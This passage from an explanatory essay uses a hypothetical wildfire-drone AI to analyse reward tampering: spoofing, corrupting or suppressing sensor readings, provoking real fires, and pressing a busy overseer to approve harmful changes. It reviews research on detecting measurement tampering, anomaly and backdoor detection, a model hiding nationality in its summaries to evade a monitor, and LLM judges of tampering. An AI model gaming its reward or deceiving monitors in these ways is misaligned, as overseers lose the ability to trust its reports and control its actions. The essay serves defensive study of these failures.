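Everything else depends on the overseer, who may be busy and approve a harmful recalibration that the system describes as routine maintenance. Farquhar and colleagues note that such manipulation is more likely when an agent can explain its action before the overseer judges it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval, although short-sighted training greatly reduces the opportunities.

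An overseer who bases approval on results can restore the original incentive. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each applicant from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone when approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, but not when approval ignored the eventual decision.

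A fire service could easily make the same mistake by giving more approval to whatever the system did on days that ended in a successful rescue. Maintenance flights with smoke canisters or hot batteries would then earn high approval, so the system would gain from the alarm through the overseer. The safest approver Farquhar and colleagues describe judges an action only by whether it would help the overseer finish the job personally. That standard is also the most restrictive, since it rules out good ideas the overseer can't follow.

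They advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA both because of this loss of performance and because the risks from those systems were limited. It is harder to call the risks limited after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The designs compared

A designer can combine these options. The owners could score the wildfire system's work on quiet days by approval and its response to fires by the forest's losses. The system would then have little reason to drive campers away in spring, because the losses avoided in August would not count towards its score for that spring day. The table assumes that tampering takes some effort and, unless otherwise noted, that the owners award points for containing fires.

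| What the payoff depends on | Spoofing | Corrupting | Provoking | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fires | No gain if the score tracks real fires | No gain if needless launches lose enough points | Still pays, unless the owners score losses instead | No gain if undetected fires count |
| The system's beliefs | No gain if the owners read the beliefs correctly | No gain from changing the detector, but changing how the owners read beliefs may pay | Still pays | Pays if responding loses points and only confident beliefs count |
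| The counterfactual reading | No gain unless it misleads the estimate | No gain unless it changes the estimate | No gain within the comparison period, but accidental fires may get no response | No gain if the estimate doesn't need the blocked sensor |
| Immediate reward and approval | Pays within one step or if the overseer approves | Pays within one step or if the overseer approves | Pays within one step or if the overseer approves, and may happen by accident | Pays within one step or if the overseer approves |

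## Telling a real emergency from a tampered reading

Owners who score real fires must find out after each alarm whether there was a fire. Researchers call the general version of this task *measurement tampering detection*. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers cases where several measurements all indicate that something happened. The task is to determine whether it did happen or whether an AI system tampered with the measurements to make it look that way. The paper calls the first case a *real positive* and the second a *fake positive*.

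The detector learns from two sets of cases. The *trusted set* contains simple cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases, some of which involve tampering. The developers don't know which ones, and they use the true answers only to score the finished detector.

### The four datasets

The simplest of Roger and colleagues' four datasets consists of short programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault, and three measurements then check how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether a printed list of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so they always give the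 expected result.

Another dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories, the AI plans to fool its auditors instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reviewing the transactions. In a third dataset, a language model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the detector must work out from features of the new text whether the last condition applied. The fourth uses test results to judge whether a program is correct.

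Roger and colleagues created the mismatches between measurements and truth in these datasets themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, so the detectors were never tested against an AI that was trying to get past them.

### How the detectors work

Each method starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict them accurately, the model may have to infer whether the diamond is still there. Most methods then train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to find that information.

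*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses failed attempts, such as when an AI fools one camera but not another. The probe learns to separate cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering. *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third method removes from the model's internal numbers whatever most directly shows that all the measurements were positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself, but doesn't teach it the overall result for untrusted cases in which every measurement was positive.

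Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. This number, the *AUROC*, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe these scores as close to that of a probe trained on the true answers in one place, and as not close in another. On the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, but the best method was far from perfect. No method did better than the simplest baselines at judging whether programs were correct.

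These scores date from 2023 and cover models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so they are little evidence of how well a detector built on a current model could perform. Later results come from related tasks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases that a model processes in an unusual way. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

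*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models. The method makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the model's error changes on a new input and on trusted inputs. If the model handles them in the same way, the errors should rise and fall together. But the anomalies in these tests were *backdoors*, hidden behaviours planted in the model and triggered by a particular input. Tampering with a reading by placing a smoke canister beside a mast plants nothing in the model, so these tests didn't cover it.

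Owners could also ask the system why the reading is high, since a system that opened a canister has information about the cause. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Suppose that inspectors judge every training alarm correctly. The system might learn to report whether there is a fire, or it might learn to report what the inspectors would conclude. The two give the same answers until there is an alarm that would fool the inspectors. The theorem shows only that the second outcome is possible, and it covers training methods based on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out probes.

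### When the suspect report is "there is a fire"

For the wildfire system, the measurements might be a gas sensor, an infrared camera and an ordinary camera. A real positive is an alarm caused by a real fire, and owners would have very few to learn from. The diamond dataset has 2,500 trusted positives for training. If fires break out near a mast on 0.1% of days, owners with 100 masts would see about 37 fires a year and need 68 years to collect 2,500.

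Drills could fill the gap, but drill fires are usually small, and crews light them in mild weather at places they have chosen. A detector trained on drills may learn to recognize drills rather than emergencies. Dirtiness probing would be especially prone to this, because it treats any difference from the trusted positives as a sign of tampering, and a large fire in a high wind differs from a drill in many ways. Keenan and colleagues' method might have the same problem, because a genuine emergency may be unlike the training data. They report early success at flagging such inputs and present it as an advantage.

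Conflicting measurements are also weaker evidence of tampering in a forest than in the vault, because fog can hide a fire from a camera while the gas sensor picks it up. Roger and colleagues note that measurements can also disagree without tampering in two of their datasets, the rewritten texts and the program tests. The methods did poorly on the program tests, though it isn't clear that such disagreements were the reason.

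Their score also leaves out suppression, in which tampering hides a real emergency. It covers only cases in which all the measurements are positive, because Roger and colleagues worry less about good work that looks bad than about the reverse. That is reasonable when a program fails its tests, but a detector that examines only alarms would miss a blocked sensor that shows no fire while a hillside burns.

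### The base rates

A checker that is usually right can still be wrong about many of the alarms it accepts. Suppose that real fires occur in 0.1% of periods and spoofed alarms in 1%, and that a checker judges 95% of each correctly. In 100,000 periods there are 100 fires and 1,000 spoofed alarms. The checker accepts 95 of the fires and 50 of the spoofed alarms, so the share of accepted alarms that are real is

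95 / (95 + 50) ≈ 66%.

The checker helps a great deal, because without it only 9% of launches would be for real fires. But a third of launches still happen when there is no fire, and the drones fail to launch for five real fires.

The owners can make the checker stricter, but it will then reject more real alarms. To see how many, suppose the checker scores every alarm, and the scores of real and spoofed alarms form two bell curves of equal width. Only the cut-off changes between the rows of this table.

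| Spoofed alarms accepted, out of 1,000 | Real fires refused, out of 100 | Share of accepted alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 33% |
| 50 | 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 17 | 89% |
| 1 | 42 | 98% |

Moving from the second row to the third avoids 40 needless launches but leaves about 12 more fires to burn. That is worthwhile only if ignoring a fire is less than about three and a half times as bad as a needless launch, and few owners would believe that.

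On the same assumption, this checker has an AUROC of 0.99. Roger and colleagues reached 0.93 on the diamond programs. A detector with that score would have to refuse about a third of real fires to accept no more than 5% of spoofs.

The checker also affects how often the system spoofs alarms. With the earlier payoffs, a false alarm is worth 10 to the system and spoofing subtracts 1, so the system gains from spoofing only if the checker accepts more than one spoof in ten. Setting the cut-off so that the checker accepts just under 10% of spoofs would deter spoofing while refusing only about two real fires in a hundred, which looks like the best choice for these numbers.

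The checker works only if the system can't tell which spoofs will pass. If one kind of smoke always fools the checker, a system that discovers this will use that kind every time, however low the checker's average error rate is. Roger and colleagues say future work should test detectors against systems that try to evade them.

Choosing the cut-off is a separate problem when nobody knows which past alarms were real. In the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to let 5% of fake positives through. Their two best probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But that dataset had four real positives for every fake one, while the forest has ten spoofed alarms for every fire. The owners would therefore have to estimate the curve for real fires from a small minority of the scores.

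### Models that convict an honest reporter

Owners might have a language model read the sensor's log and judge whether an emergency is real or the reading was tampered with. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested how well models make this kind of judgment in a simple game. Each round, a player picks one of two options, exactly one of which is worth a point, and a "source" reports the result. After round 4, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

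If the reports suddenly reverse, either the options swapped or the source began giving false reports. The reports are identical in both cases, so watching for longer doesn't help. Nik Khah builds on a 2017 proof by Everitt and others that an agent can't resolve this sort of ambiguity from its rewards alone and needs better information about whatever reports them. In the game, that information is a single verified record of one round's true result. The source is accurate if its report matches the record. Otherwise its reports are false and will stay false, because a source that starts giving false reports never stops.

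Nik Khah tested three large open models on 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings. The models had to choose between a real emergency and a tampered reading by answering with one letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often they were right.

| Model | Honest source, nothing changed | Honest source, options swapped | Lying source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 76% | 93–94% |
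| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 52% | nearly 100% |

The middle column is the closest to a fire alarm, since the world did change and the source reported it correctly. It is also the least reliable column, because some of the errors come from misreading the prompt. Even when the prompt stated the answer, Qwen 72B was right 89% of the time in that situation and Llama 74%. Under a strict reading of the rules Nik Khah set in advance, those two figures don't count, and neither does Llama's 74% in the first column. The main evidence is Qwen 72B's score of 62% in cases where nothing had changed. It classified an honest source as lying in the other 38%, although it made no errors when the prompt stated the answer.

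Nik Khah offers no mechanism for this, but the controls rule out some simple explanations. The models' answers matched the rule of calling the source a liar whenever the reports reversed only about half the time, so they weren't just following that rule. Telling them that swaps and lies were about equally common didn't help much. Details with no bearing on the answer changed the results. Both Qwen models cleared an honest source 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama did 21 to 32 points worse when the later of two letters in the list of possible answers stood for "honest". Neither detail changed the accuracy on lying sources by more than 3.5 points.

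The record itself may make some models more likely to call the source a liar. When the reports had not reversed, Qwen 72B called the source a liar 19% of the time without a record and 38% of the time with a record showing that the source had told the truth. Llama did so 4% of the time when the prompt said that nothing had changed, and 29% of the time when the prompt also included a record that agreed with the source. But Qwen 32B did not show this effect, so it can't be the whole explanation.

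A fire checker with Qwen 72B's error rates in the unchanged situation would catch all 1,000 spoofed alarms but reject 38 of the 100 real fires. The models are old, however, and might do better if they could reason before answering. The study is therefore weaker evidence that current models would fail this way than that developers should test the two kinds of error separately, since Qwen 72B would have scored perfectly on a test with only spoofed alarms.

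A correct verdict didn't always lead to a correct decision. In a separate prompt about the same history, Nik Khah asked which of two new options was worth a point. When the Qwen models had correctly called the source a liar, they still took its word about the new options more than 80% of the time. Owners who use a model as a checker should therefore use a fixed rule to turn its verdict into a launch or a refusal, so that the model doesn't make a second decision.

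### Second sensors and outside confirmation

A second check helps if the system can't fool it in the same way as the first. Suppose the drones launch only if two checkers both accept an alarm, and each checker is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they accept only 2 or 3 of the 1,000 spoofed alarms, and 97% of accepted alarms are real. They also reject about 10 of the 100 fires, because either one can block a launch. If every spoofed alarm that fools one checker also fools the other, they still reject about 10 fires but accept 50 spoofed alarms, so only 64% of accepted alarms are real, which is slightly worse than with one checker.

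The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of protection. The owners need to know whether a single action by the system could affect all the sensors, and how long each sensor takes to respond.

| Confirmation | Can the system influence it together with the mast sensor? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Second gas sensor on the same mast | Yes, with one canister | Seconds |
| Camera on the system's own drone | Yes, because the system chooses where it looks | The flight to the site |
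| Gas sensor on a distant mast | Only with a second canister | Until the smoke drifts there |
| Ranger with a separate camera | Only by deceiving the ranger | Minutes, if someone is on duty |

Even if every picture the drone's camera sends is genuine, the system could send only those in which haze resembles smoke. Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the dark with hard evidence*, study a decision-maker who learns over time from data that an agent passes on. They show that, under some conditions, the agent can distort what the decision-maker learns almost without limit, even when it can report only verifiable evidence. Owners can avoid this by having the camera send every image straight to the person or program that confirms the alarm.

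Owners can also test the sensor itself. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for inspectors who verify nuclear arms treaties. The inspectors put a radiation detector through a random sequence of settings and record its output. Later they repeat the sequence, and a different output suggests that somebody has changed the detector. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) extends the method to comparisons between detectors, but reports that a simple threshold may not be enough to identify tampering. A similar test could reveal that the wildfire system had recalibrated its smoke sensor, as long as the system couldn't learn the sequence and replay the old output. It wouldn't reveal a canister, because a spoofed sensor still works correctly.

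Waiting for confirmation can let more fires spread out of control than the checker's mistakes do. Suppose the drones contain 60% of fires if they launch at once, and each minute of delay lowers that rate by 3 percentage points. With the 95% checker and no delay, they contain 57 of 100 fires. With a perfect confirmation that takes 10 minutes, they contain 30. The perfect confirmation is better only if it takes less than a minute.

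The owners can recover most of this loss by launching at once and holding back only the suppressant. If the flight takes four minutes, a ranger who answers within that time causes no delay. But the system then launches on an unconfirmed alarm, so it must earn nothing from the flight itself. If it scored points for time in the air, it could gain from a spoofed alarm even if the ranger later rejected it.

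### Real fires that the system started

A fire that the system provokes is a real positive by Roger and colleagues' definitions, so even a detector with an AUROC of 1 would accept it, and so would an honest ranger. The 95% checker only slightly reduces the system's gain from provoking a fire, from 3 to 0.95 × 6 − 3 = 2.7.

Catching this requires evidence about the cause, such as where the fire began, where the drones were and how hot their batteries had been. The drones should respond to the fire whatever caused it, so the owners can investigate after it is out. They can take weeks, because the investigation affects only what the system earns.

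An investigation can also make more mistakes than an alarm check and still be useful. If the owners deduct 10 points whenever they find that the system caused a fire, they remove its incentive to cause fires by catching just over 27% of those it causes. If they wrongly blame it for 5% of natural fires, its average reward for responding to one falls from 6 to 5.5, so it still has good reason to respond. These figures assume that the system can't choose which of its fires the investigators will trace or alter the records they use.

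Failed attempts may help here, as they do in probing for evidence of tampering. A drone that tried and failed to start a fire may leave scorched grass where it landed. No alarm would draw attention to it, so the owners would have to inspect the ground on quiet days.
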